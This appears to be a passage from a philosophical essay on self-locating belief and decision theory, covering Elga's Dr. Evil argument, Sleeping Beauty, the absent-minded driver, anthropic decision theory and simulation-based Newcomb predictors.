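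He defends the principle with a story about Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The toss doesn't affect the copying. Elga makes these claims about Al's credences when he wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. It should still be 10% on the supposition that he is Al.
3. It should still be 10% on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

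The second claim implies that "tails and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". The third implies that "tails and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and I am Al". So, given tails, he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate. With the first claim, this gives 45% to each tails possibility and 5% to each heads possibility, so his credence that he is Al is 1/2.

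The third claim is the controversial one. To support it, Elga changes the story so that only Al or his duplicate wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they put Al into one. Whoever wakes then knows that one of the two combinations in the third claim is true. Elga thinks this person has learned nothing about the coin and should still have a credence of 10% in heads.

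Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this reasoning is circular. A short calculation shows the problem. Suppose that Al would have credence a in being Al, however the coin landed. Once he learns that one of the two combinations is true, his credence in heads should be

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

This is 10% only if a is 1/2. If a is 0.6, it is about 14%. So Elga can say that waking up leaves the credence in heads unchanged only if he already assumes that Al is equally likely to be either person. Azhar and colleagues still consider equal credences very reasonable when there is no reason for unequal ones, but they deny that Elga has derived them. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares Elga's reasoning to a familiar mistake about a game show. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty door, and many contestants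 wrongly think they have no reason to switch to the other closed door.

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson thinks that you can treat two possibilities equally without giving each a credence of 1/2. He distinguishes *risk*, where you have good reason to assign a particular probability, from *uncertainty*, where you don't. A spin of a fair roulette wheel involves risk, but whether you are Al is uncertain, because having no evidence either way isn't a good reason to assign 1/2. Weatherson would represent Al's opinion by a range of credences, such as 0.2 to 0.8, with the same range for each possibility.

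He also explains how the coin could become uncertain when Al wakes. Suppose Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane, who knows nothing about the horses, can give each number on the die a probability of 1/6. Then she hears that Mack has won. She now knows that the die shows the winning horse's number, so she may no longer be able to give each number that probability. In the coma case, whoever wakes up similarly knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

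I find this a strong objection to Elga's argument, but it makes little difference to what Dr. Evil should do. With the payoffs above, surrendering is better at every credence between 0.2 and 0.8. CDT would fail to settle what he should do only if the range extended below 1/11.

Weatherson's other objection is more troublesome for a theory that averages over hypotheses. Suppose there are infinitely many duplicates of Morgan, numbered from zero. If Morgan must give equal credence to having each number, her credence in each must be zero, even though she is certain that she has some number. This violates *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of a numbered list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true is the sum of their probabilities.

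It also makes some bets impossible to value. Suppose Morgan has an unknown number L written on her left leg and another, R, on her right, and any combination is possible. Whatever L is, only finitely many values of R are no larger, so she should be certain that R is larger. But by the same reasoning, whatever R is, she should be certain that L is at least as large. A bet that L is at least as large as R is therefore worth nothing to her if she averages over the values of L, and its full prize if she averages over the values of R. Weatherson shows that related trouble can arise even when the possibility of infinitely many duplicates has probability zero.

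Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by creating brains in vats that match his mental state and arranging for each to be tortured if it surrenders. With the payoffs above, one brain would be enough. Dr. Evil would then give credence 1/3 to each of three possibilities: that he is Dr. Evil, Dup or the brain. Carrying on would be worth (10 − 100 + 0)/3 = −30, and surrendering would be worth (0 + 0 − 100)/3, or about −33. The defence force could respond by making more duplicates of its own. Elga himself is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on who made more brains.

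### Sleeping Beauty

You can be unsure which occasion you are facing even if nobody has copied you. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga made famous in 2000, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

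*Thirders*, including Elga, answer 1/3. *Halfers*, including Lewis, answer 1/2.

| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Elga and Lewis both think that if the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely. Elga adds that the researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, since they will wake Beauty on Monday either way. If she learned that it was Monday, she should then think heads and tails equally likely too, because the fair coin would not have been tossed yet. Lewis replies that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking. On his view, learning that it is Monday should raise her credence in heads to 2/3. Many people find this hard to believe, so some halfers, called *double halfers*, say that her credence should stay at 1/2.

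In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues that Lewis's position conflicts with his own principles. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both days, however the coin lands. While she is dreaming, she has no new evidence about the coin, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. Some of that 1/2 must go to "Tuesday, heads", since she can't tell which day it is. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out "Tuesday, heads", so her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If she gave each combination of day and coin result a credence of 1/4 during the dream, her credence in heads falls to 1/3.

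A halfer could answer that the original Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans replies that the original problem includes no such condition. The argument also applies only to halfers who, like Lewis, let Beauty update in the usual way when she learns something about what day it is. A double halfer can reject that step.

### Two bets at every waking

Bets can test these answers. Suppose someone offers Beauty the same bet every time she wakes. She loses $15 if the coin landed heads and wins $10 if it landed tails. She wakes twice on tails, so, judged on Sunday, always accepting is worth 0.5 × (−$15) + 0.5 × $20 = $2.50, and she should want to be someone who accepts. If the loss on heads were $30, always accepting would be worth 0.5 × (−$30) + 0.5 × $20 = −$5, and she should want to be someone who refuses.

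When she wakes, what she should do depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. Assume that she expects to make the same choice on both days if she wakes twice. Under EDT, accepting is a sign that she accepts on the other day too, so she counts $20 on tails. Under CDT, she counts only $10, because whatever she does on the other day is outside her control. The table gives the value of accepting compared with refusing:

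| | Lose $15 or win $10 | Lose $30 or win $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepting, judged on Sunday | $2.50 | −$5.00 |
| Thirder with CDT | $1.67 | −$3.33 |
| Halfer with EDT | $2.50 | −$5.00 |
| Halfer with CDT | −$2.50 | −$10.00 |
| Thirder with EDT | $8.33 | $3.33 |

A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT both accept the good bet and refuse the bad one. A halfer who follows CDT refuses the good bet, and a thirder who follows EDT accepts the bad one.

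Briggs explains why in general terms. Let P(W) be Beauty's probability for a world W before she considers which day it is, N(W) the number of times she wakes in it, and X(W) what the bet pays at each waking. Always accepting is a good idea if

Σ P(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0.

A thirder already includes N(W) in her credences, because she doubles the weight of tails to reflect its two wakings. An evidentialist includes N(W) in the payoffs. A thirder who follows EDT therefore counts the extra waking twice, and a halfer who follows CDT doesn't count it at all.

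These mistakes can lead to a guaranteed loss. Briggs sets out a pair of bets that Christopher Hitchcock designed for halfers, one for Sunday and one for every waking:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −$15 | $15 |
| Bet at each waking | $10 | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A halfer who follows CDT considers both bets fair and will accept them if the bookmaker adds a few cents to each. On tails she loses the second bet twice, so her total is −$5. A halfer who follows EDT sees that accepting the second bet probably means losing $20 on tails, so she refuses it. For a thirder who follows EDT, Briggs reverses the Sunday bet and offers another at each waking that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. She expects to win it twice on tails, so she values it at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0, plus a few cents, and accepts. Like the halfer who follows CDT, she loses $5 however the coin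 lands.

Briggs proves that no such set of bets exists against the other two combinations. Briggs assumes that Beauty makes the same choice at indistinguishable wakings, that her accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin, and that accepting it has no effects besides the stated payoff.

### Should a causal theorist be a thirder?

Briggs concludes that causal theorists should be thirders and evidentialists should be halfers. It would be strange for Beauty to choose her beliefs about a coin because they make her decision theory more profitable, so Briggs adds an argument about accuracy. Let x be her credence in heads. A common measure of its inaccuracy is (1 − x)² if the coin landed heads and x² if it landed tails. If every waking counts, her expected total inaccuracy is

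0.5 × (1 − x)² + 0.5 × 2x²,

which is lowest when x is 1/3. If she takes the average over the wakings in each world instead, it is 0.5 × (1 − x)² + 0.5 × x², which is lowest when x is 1/2.

Briggs thinks causal theorists should prefer total accuracy, since being accurate on one day doesn't cause Beauty to be accurate on the other. Evidentialists should prefer average accuracy, since being accurate on one day is conclusive evidence that she is equally accurate on the other. But a halfer who follows CDT could deny that her theory of action has anything to do with how she measures accuracy. According to Ackermans, in 2025 Schwarz defended Lewis's credences with a rule that uses average accuracy.

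Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (2008), defends the combination that Briggs rejects. At each waking, Beauty can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Her dependency hypotheses must include how the coin landed, what day it is and what she does on the other day, if there is one. If she is a halfer, her expected payoffs are:

| | Buys on the other day | Doesn't buy on the other day |
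|---|---|---|
| Buys now | −$10 | $10 |
| Doesn't buy now | −$20 | $0 |

Buying is better by $10 in both columns, so under CDT she buys, and she loses $10 on average. Schwarz accepts this. The table has the structure of a twin prisoner's dilemma in which Beauty's twin is herself on another day. She would like to refuse on both days, but she can control only what she does now. An extra ticket that costs $65 and pays $140 on tails turns the average loss into a certain loss of $5, and he thinks she should still buy both.

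A reader objected that the twins are different people, whereas Beauty loses her own money both times. Schwarz answered that the payoff table already includes this. He is right, and anyone who would defect against an exact copy should find his position consistent. But only a causal theorist who is a halfer has to accept the loss. A thirder values the ticket at 1/3 × $60 − 2/3 × $40, or about −$6.67, so she turns it down without supposing that she controls what she does on the other day.

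### The 2026 case for changing the decision theory

In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) agrees with Briggs about which combinations work but draws the opposite lesson. Zhang thinks there are independent reasons to be a halfer, both in the original problem and in a version with a quantum coin, and concludes that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty.

One of Zhang's reasons is that CDT normally applies when something relevant has already happened and can't be changed, such as the prediction in Newcomb's problem. If it is Monday, Beauty hasn't yet made her Tuesday decision. But the timing doesn't matter as long as she can't influence the other decision, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and erasing her memory of Monday prevents her Monday decision from influencing her Tuesday one.

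Zhang also denies that Beauty faces a certain loss, because if she can work out that accepting and refusing both have a negative expected value, she can decline to take part in the experiment, or demand that the researchers stop it as soon as she hears about the second bet. This is sensible advice if she has those options, but it doesn't help her choose if she has already woken up and can only accept or refuse.

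Zhang's remaining reason concerns a version in which Beauty wakes 100 times on tails, so she is more likely to make different choices on different days. Zhang thinks this should make CDT more suitable, yet a halfer who follows it loses even more. But CDT doesn't assume that her choices will vary. In Schwarz's table, she should buy whether or not she is certain that she buys on the other day. With 100 wakings, a thirder's credence in heads is 1/101, so under CDT she would refuse Hitchcock's waking bet. All three of Zhang's complaints are about halfers who follow CDT. They give a causal theorist a reason to be a thirder unless Zhang's separate arguments for 1/2 succeed.

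Vincent Conitzer showed in 2015 that EDT can lead to a certain loss too. In his variant of Sleeping Beauty, an evidentialist accepts a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, whether she is a halfer or a thirder. His argument assumes that her choice is evidence about what she does on other occasions, both when she has exactly the same information and when she has different information that plays a symmetrical role.

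Michael Titelbaum's *Technicolor Beauty*, which Zhang discusses, shows how this can cause trouble. A friend rolls a die to decide whether to show Beauty red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the other way round. If she sees red, she can rule out one of the four combinations of coin and die, heads with blue paper on Monday, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. The same reasoning gives 1/3 if she sees blue. Zhang accepts both figures, but says they don't show that her credence was 1/3 before she saw the paper, because she sees both colours if the coin lands tails.

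Suppose we now offer her the bet that loses $30 on heads and wins $10 on tails. If she thinks that accepting when she sees red is evidence that she also accepts when she sees blue, she values the bet at 1/3 × (−$30) + 2/3 × $20 = $3.33. She therefore accepts, although always accepting is worth −$5. She could avoid this by treating her choices on red and blue days as unrelated, but an evidentialist will find that hard to justify, because the colour gives her no reason to choose differently.

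### The absent-minded driver

Beauty's choice doesn't affect how many times she wakes, but Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, discuss their problem of a driver whose choice affects how many times he has to choose. He leaves a bar late at night and takes a road with two exits that look exactly alike. Taking the first exit is worth 0 to him, taking the second 4, and driving past both 1. He knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

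If he plans always to take the exit, he gets 0, and if he plans never to take it, he gets 1. He does better by randomising. Suppose he drives on with probability p at each exit. He then has a probability of p(1 − p) of leaving at the second exit and p² of passing both, so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the expected payoff is then 4/3.

He is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second. If he divides his credence in proportion when he reaches an exit, he gives 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to the second. This is *generalised thirding*: your credence in being at a particular point is proportional to your chance of reaching it under your plan. It also gives the thirder's answer for Beauty, because her three possible wakings each have a 1/2 chance of happening.

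Under CDT, the driver evaluates what he does now and assumes that he follows the plan at the other exit:

- taking the exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- driving on: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. He now expects 8/5, though he expected only 4/3 in the bar, because generalised thirding gives double weight to journeys on which he reaches both exits, and these are the only ones on which he gets anything.

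The result depends on using CDT with these credences. Suppose the driver divides his credence as before, but assumes instead that he will use the same probability at the next exit if he hasn't reached it yet. Piccione and Rubinstein report that the only plan he would then stick to is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of only about 1.19. Like a thirder who follows EDT, he has given the second exit extra weight in his credences and then also counted his current choice as affecting what he does there.

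Piccione and Rubinstein don't think this settles how the driver should reason. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that he can determine only what he does at the exit where he is, so the causal calculation is correct. Piccione and Rubinstein answer that he will face identical circumstances at the other exit, so it is strange for him to treat a change of mind as a one-off that shows nothing about what he will do there. The causal theorist can accept that it is evidence of what he will do at the other exit, but she denies that it gives him control over what he does there.

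### Plans that pass the test but aren't the best

If the driver's plan is to drive on with probability p, then at an exit the causal value of driving on minus that of leaving is

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p).

His expected payoff is 4p − 3p², and the numerator is the slope of that function. So driving on looks better when raising p slightly would improve his plan, and leaving looks better when lowering p slightly would. No small change in p improves the best plan, so that plan passes the causal test.

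In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) call a plan an *equilibrium* under CDT with generalised thirding if the agent would never want to change a single act while keeping to the plan elsewhere. They prove the general result that these equilibria are exactly the plans that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard test in optimisation. Roughly, a plan passes if no small permitted change to it has a positive first-order effect on the expected payoff. Every best plan passes, but an inferior plan can pass too, because the test covers only small changes.

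Suppose, for example, that a forgetful driver must turn left or right at each of two identical junctions. Turning left both times is worth 3, turning right both times is worth 1, and one turn of each kind is worth nothing. If he plans always to turn right, then at either junction he expects to turn right at the other. Turning right now is worth 1 and turning left is worth 0, so he keeps turning right. The plan passes the test although always turning left is worth three times as much. Turning left with probability 1/4 also passes, since left and right are then each worth 3/4, but it is worse than either of the other plans.

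Aumann, Hart and Perry accepted that such a driver may fail to reach the best outcome, because he can coordinate with himself only before he sets out. I think this is a limitation of CDT. Once he is on the road, following CDT can mean keeping to a bad plan as well as a good one. Under EDT, he would treat turning left now as evidence that he turns left at the other junction, so he would switch.

EDT doesn't remove the problem altogether. Tewolde and colleagues also study equilibria for evidentialists who use a generalised form of double halving. These evidentialists change what they do at all the junctions that look alike, but assume they follow the old plan at junctions that look different. If the two junctions had different signs, such an evidentialist could get stuck turning right too.

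The paper also gives a practical reason to be interested in equilibria. Finding a best plan is proved to be NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every such problem, but standard methods that improve a plan by small steps can help find a causal equilibrium. The paper's examples include computer systems that must delete private data, and copies of one program running on many phones without contact with each other. Like the driver, such a program may have to act without information that it had earlier or has elsewhere.

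### Treating the copies' choices as linked

In 2011, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to make these decisions without first working out how likely you are to be each copy. In his *anthropic decision theory*, you use the ordinary probability of each possible world, without adjusting it for how many copies or wakings that world contains. You then choose as if you were making all the decisions linked to yours at once, such as those of exact copies with the same information.

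If Beauty accepts a bet, she accepts it at every waking. The bet that loses $15 on heads therefore has an expected value of $2.50, and the one that loses $30 has an expected value of −$5, the same values they have on Sunday. The absent-minded driver chooses one probability for both exits and gets an expected payoff of 4/3. The driver who must turn twice chooses left.

These are good results, and Armstrong gets them without taking sides between halfers and thirders. But he has to reject the causal theorist's claim that you should evaluate only what your own act influences. His approach resembles FDT in this respect, so he too has to explain which decisions are linked when the copies aren't exactly alike.

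He also needs to know whose payoffs count. This is easy for Beauty, who keeps the winnings from both days. Suppose instead that a fair coin determines whether there is one person or two exact copies, and each person can pay x for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails. If they care about the total payoff, buying is worth

0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so they should pay up to 2/3 of a dollar, as a selfish thirder would under CDT. If they care about the average payoff, buying is worth 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − x, so they should pay only up to half a dollar, as a selfish halfer would under CDT. On Armstrong's view, they disagree about what they value, not about how likely the coin is to have landed tails.

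It is less clear what a selfish person should do. If Dr. Evil and Dup make linked choices, carrying on is worth 10 for Dr. Evil and −100 for Dup. They should surrender if both payoffs count equally, but carry on if only the original's counts, in which case the force will torture Dup. Dr. Evil can't apply the rule of caring only about himself until he decides whether "himself" means the original or whichever of the two he is. If he means the latter, he has to weigh the two payoffs, and the obvious way would be to use his credence about which one he is.

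## If a predictor works by simulating you, does the theory recommend one box?

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a detailed simulation of you and puts the million in the opaque box if the simulated person takes only that box. You are then in Dr. Evil's position, because as you deliberate, you may be the simulated person. If you are, nobody has filled the real box yet, and your choice will determine whether the million goes in.

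The statistician Neal (2006) concludes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that you should take only the opaque box if the predictor works by simulating you. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considers himself a one-boxer, writes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him is one based on such a simulation.

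The real person's winnings depend on who you are and what the other one of you does:

| | You are real, other takes one | You are real, other takes both | You are simulated, other takes one | You are simulated, other takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 if you are real, and taking one is better by $1,000,000 if you are simulated, so the dominance argument no longer applies. If your credence that you are simulated is s, the causal advantage of taking one box is

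1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s).

If s, your probability of being the simulation, is 1/2, the expected gain from taking one box instead of two is $499,500. The gain is positive whenever s is above 1/1001, so the theory recommends one box even if you only slightly suspect that you are the simulation.

EDT also recommends one box. If the simulation always matches the real person, EDT puts the advantage of one-boxing at $999,000, exactly twice CDT's figure. *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal's longer treatment of the problem, explains that the figures differ because CDT measures what a single choice contributes, and both you and the simulation are choosing.

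The argument also applies to the friend who can see inside the boxes. Neal points out that if the predictor simulated you without her, she isn't there. If she is there and understands the situation, he thinks she will advise you to take one box. She may be part of the simulation too, in which case she can't learn anything about the real box from the money she sees.

### What has to be true

The argument assumes that the predictor needs a simulation. You could base your choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. Aaronson therefore calls predicting your choice "you-complete", meaning that a predictor who can do it reliably must have a model of you so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you.

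A less accurate predictor doesn't need to simulate you. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by consulting church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Nobody has simulated you, so he recommends taking both boxes. He also describes a predictor who fills everyone's opaque box if most people would take only that one. If you consider yourself typical, your choice is evidence of what most people do, and EDT seems to recommend one box. But either everyone's opaque box has the million or nobody's does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

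One-boxing is most appealing when the predictor is almost perfect. Neal thinks such a predictor must simulate you, and CDT then recommends one box too. In his view, this weakens the case for EDT.

The simulated person must also have experiences that you can't distinguish from your own. Neal assumes *functionalism*, the view that anything performing the same functions as a brain has a mind. If a simulation could predict your choice without being conscious, you, being conscious, would know that you weren't one, and Neal would treat the simulation like the membership lists.

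For CDT to recommend one box, the simulated person must also care about the real person's money. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the choice, so the simulated person will never spend any of it. If you wouldn't care about the money in that case, only the possibility that you are real matters, and CDT recommends both boxes as usual. In 2006 Neal supposed that you would sympathise with the real you, or had meant to give the money to charity all along. He now doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in so narrow a sense wouldn't care about his own future either.

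An ordinary egoist cares about the future he will live through. A simulated person won't live through the real one's future, so if he is selfish, he may not care about his original. Dr. Evil is an egoist of this kind. If the problem stipulates that you want money only for yourself, the argument for one box may fail even though you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation.

It may also be impossible to copy a person well enough. In the comments on his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson says that quantum randomness wouldn't matter, because the predictor needs only the probabilities of your choices. But he allows that the predictor might be unable to learn your brain's state, since quantum mechanics doesn't let anyone copy an unknown state without disturbing it. Neal thinks coarser measurements might be enough for a good simulation, though not a perfect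 one. Copying a computer program is easy, but Neal isn't sure whether two identical runs of a conscious program would be two minds or one.

Some people will object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because you don't know that the predictor has already filled the box. Neal accepts that one could define the problem to require this knowledge, but he thinks a near-perfect predictor would then be impossible.

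### A predictor who is right 75% of the time

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) extend the argument to less accurate predictors. Suppose the opaque box has a 75% chance of holding the million if you take one box, and a 25% chance if you take both. Judged in advance, taking one box has an expected value of $750,000 and taking both has an expected value of $251,000, a difference of $499,000.

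You can imagine that the predictor works as follows:

1. The predictor tosses a fair coin.
2. If it lands heads, the predictor decides at random whether to fill the box.
3. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates you and fills the box if the simulated person takes only one.

This gives the right figures, because someone who takes one box has a 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4 chance of getting the million. It also has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, since you choose once on heads and twice on tails. You could be real after heads, real after tails or simulated after tails. A thirder gives each possibility a probability of 1/3, and a halfer gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

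| | Credence that you are simulated | Causal advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667 |
| Halfer | 1/4 | 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250 |

On average, you face the choice 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5 times. Multiplying the thirder's advantage by 1.5 gives $499,000, which equals the advantage calculated beforehand. Multiplying the halfer's advantage by 1.5 gives only $373,875.

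With a million dollars at stake, the thirder and the halfer both take one box. Suppose instead that the opaque box can hold only $2,500. Judged in advance, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $2,500 − $1,000 = $250. The thirder calculates that taking one box is better by about $167, so he still does. The halfer calculates that it is worse by $125, so he takes both. As with Beauty's bets, a causal theorist does better as a thirder.

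### When the simulations vote

Neal considers a predictor who runs three simulations and follows the majority. You now have credence 3/4 that you are one of the three, but your choice makes a difference only if the other two disagree. If everyone takes one box with probability p, independently, the causal advantage of taking one box is

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

This is zero when p is about 0.99983, which is also the best plan judged in advance, with an expected payoff of $1,000,000.08. The extra eight cents show that it can be useful for the real person and the simulations to choose differently. Neal takes this to refute the idea that they are one person who must always make the same choice.

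Even if you are sure that the predictor uses conscious simulations, and you care about the real person's money, following CDT doesn't always earn the million. If you expect everyone to take both boxes, p in the formula is zero, your vote can't change the majority, and taking both is better by $250. You therefore have no causal reason to switch to one box, even though the real person gets only $1,000 if everyone takes both.

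### What can simulations reproduce?

Suppose you do some act with probability p, and a predictor, twin or anything else that depends on your plan does the matching act with probability F(p). For the 75% predictor, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. Cooper and colleagues ask when simulations could produce such a relation. Each simulation provides an independent sample of your act, and a fixed rule g turns N samples into a probability:

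F(p) = E[g(A₁, …, A_N)],

where E is the average over the samples A₁ to A_N. They prove that this is possible exactly when F(p) and 1 − F(p) are both polynomials in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. The 75% predictor passes, because 0.25 + 0.5p equals 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), and 1 − F(p) equals 0.25p + 0.75(1 − p).

No such rule can produce the function 4p(1 − p). The function is 0 when p is 0, so the rule has to give 0 if no sample contains the act. But the function is 1 when p is 1/2, so the rule would always have to give 1 there, and it can't, because there is still some chance that no sample contains the act.

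A more complicated case involves Dorothea and her twin, Theodora, who play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Theodora decides twice, with a drug that prevents her from remembering the first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

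F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave like this if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so generalised thirding gives Dorothea credence 6/7 that she is simulated. Three plans then pass the causal test:

| Probability of cooperating | Payoff expected in advance |
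|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best plan available, but the second is the worst. Both pass because, as with the forgetful driver at his two junctions, the causal test covers only small changes. If π is a plan and u is the payoff, the plans that pass are exactly those for which

∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every act a.

The left-hand side is the slope of the expected payoff as the plan shifts towards a, and this slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

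If F isn't one of these polynomials, Dorothea can use an approximation. She imagines that Theodora runs N simulations, notes what fraction cooperate and applies F to that fraction. If three out of four cooperate, for example, Theodora uses F(0.75). If F is continuous (has no sudden jumps), the approximation gets as close as you like to F as N grows, and the best plans in the approximate problems approach the best plans in the original.

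In another version, Dorothea takes a drug that has a 20% chance of making her choose at random, and Theodora cooperates each time with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No finite number of simulations reproduces the square root. But if N is large enough, the only plan that passes the causal test is to cooperate for certain, which is also the best plan in the original problem.

Since the test depends only on slopes, Cooper and colleagues also offer a method without simulations, *generalised generalised thirding*. It requires F to be differentiable, so that it has a well-defined slope everywhere. Dorothea gives each thing that depends on her a weight ρ and a rule τ for how it responds to her acts. If she shifts her plan π by a small fraction ε towards an act a, its plan changes as follows:

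F(π + ε(a − π)) ≈ F(π) + ερ[τ(a) − F(π)].

So as her plan moves towards a, its plan moves towards τ(a) at ρ times the rate. Her credence that she is in a given position is proportional to ρ times the number of times she expects that position to occur. In the example with the square root, one suitable choice of weights gives her credence 1/6 that she is herself and 5/6 that she is Theodora on one of her two occasions. If she is herself, cooperating loses 2. If she is Theodora, it raises the chance that both occasions go well by 0.2, which is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Cooperating is therefore better by 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6. Whenever F is differentiable, the plan that is best when judged in advance passes this test.

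### When no belief about yourself will help

Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that you will drink it, so F jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as p is above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best plan is never to drink. But if you plan never to drink, you are certain that the wine is safe, so drinking would be better by 1 if you are the real person. If you are the prediction, nothing you do matters, because the real person won't drink. So you have a causal reason to abandon the plan.

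Cooper and colleagues use this example to prove that the method can't cover every case. The best plan doesn't pass here under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two reasonable conditions: the theory gives some credence to being an exact copy of yourself that has a chance of existing, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

Correlated acts cause another failure. Suppose the seller who offers two boxes for $1 each simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't buy, or in a random box if it buys neither. If the buyer and the simulation can toss separate coins, the best plan is to buy a random box, which earns $0.50 on average. If their choices always match, as they would if both were runs of one program using the same pseudorandom numbers, every purchase loses $1 and the best plan is to buy nothing. But whatever the real buyer believes about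 the simulation, he thinks at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing the $3. The possibility that he is the simulation gives him no reason to refuse, so CDT still recommends buying.

### Could you be a prediction that nobody simulates?

Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should perhaps identify with a prediction even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate you. Whether you might be some entity could depend only on how it behaves or functions, and an accurate prediction will behave as you do.

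This is much harder to accept than the original argument. In the town of Norwegians and Italians, an 80% accurate predictor corresponds to one who runs a simulation 60% of the time, so a thirder should have credence 0.6/1.6 = 3/8 that she is simulated. But the predictor has only looked up bowling scores. If you are conscious and a forecast based on bowling scores isn't, you already know you aren't the forecast.

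Under this method, you must sometimes also ignore what you can see. Cooper and colleagues want it to work for twins who wear differently coloured shoes, so they allow you to give credence to being the other twin even though you can see your own shoes.

The credences also depend on an arbitrary choice of model. Suppose the 75% predictor always runs a simulation, then predicts the simulation's choice with probability 3/4 and the opposite choice with probability 1/4. Your credence that you are simulated is now 1/2 instead of 1/3, although the chance of the million given each act is the same as before. The causal advantage of one box is 1/2 × $500,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $249,500, and since you face the choice twice, the total is again $499,000. If a simulation exists, the predictor's actual method determines which credence is right. Otherwise nothing does, and the credence looks more like a step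 in a calculation than a belief about who you are.

The mathematics is also the same for a forecast as for a gene. In the smoking example, the credence in cancer was 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given not smoking. If you treat the cancer as depending on your plan, your credence that your choice determines whether you have cancer is 3/8. Not smoking, which EDT recommends, is then better by 3/8 × 10 − 5/8 × 1 = 3.125. You could reply that a gene doesn't behave or reason as you do, but that relies on a view about what you could be, which the theorems don't provide.

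### Is it still a causal theory?

The same question came up in the discussion of an online post, *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. A critic objected that simulating a decision amounts to backward causation, because the predictor acts on the decision before the agent makes it. The reply was that the agent may be choosing before the predictor acts, in which case her choice causes the prediction in the ordinary forward direction. This is a good reply when a conscious simulation exists. It doesn't change the theory, because the agent only has to recognise that she doesn't know whether she is in the simulation.

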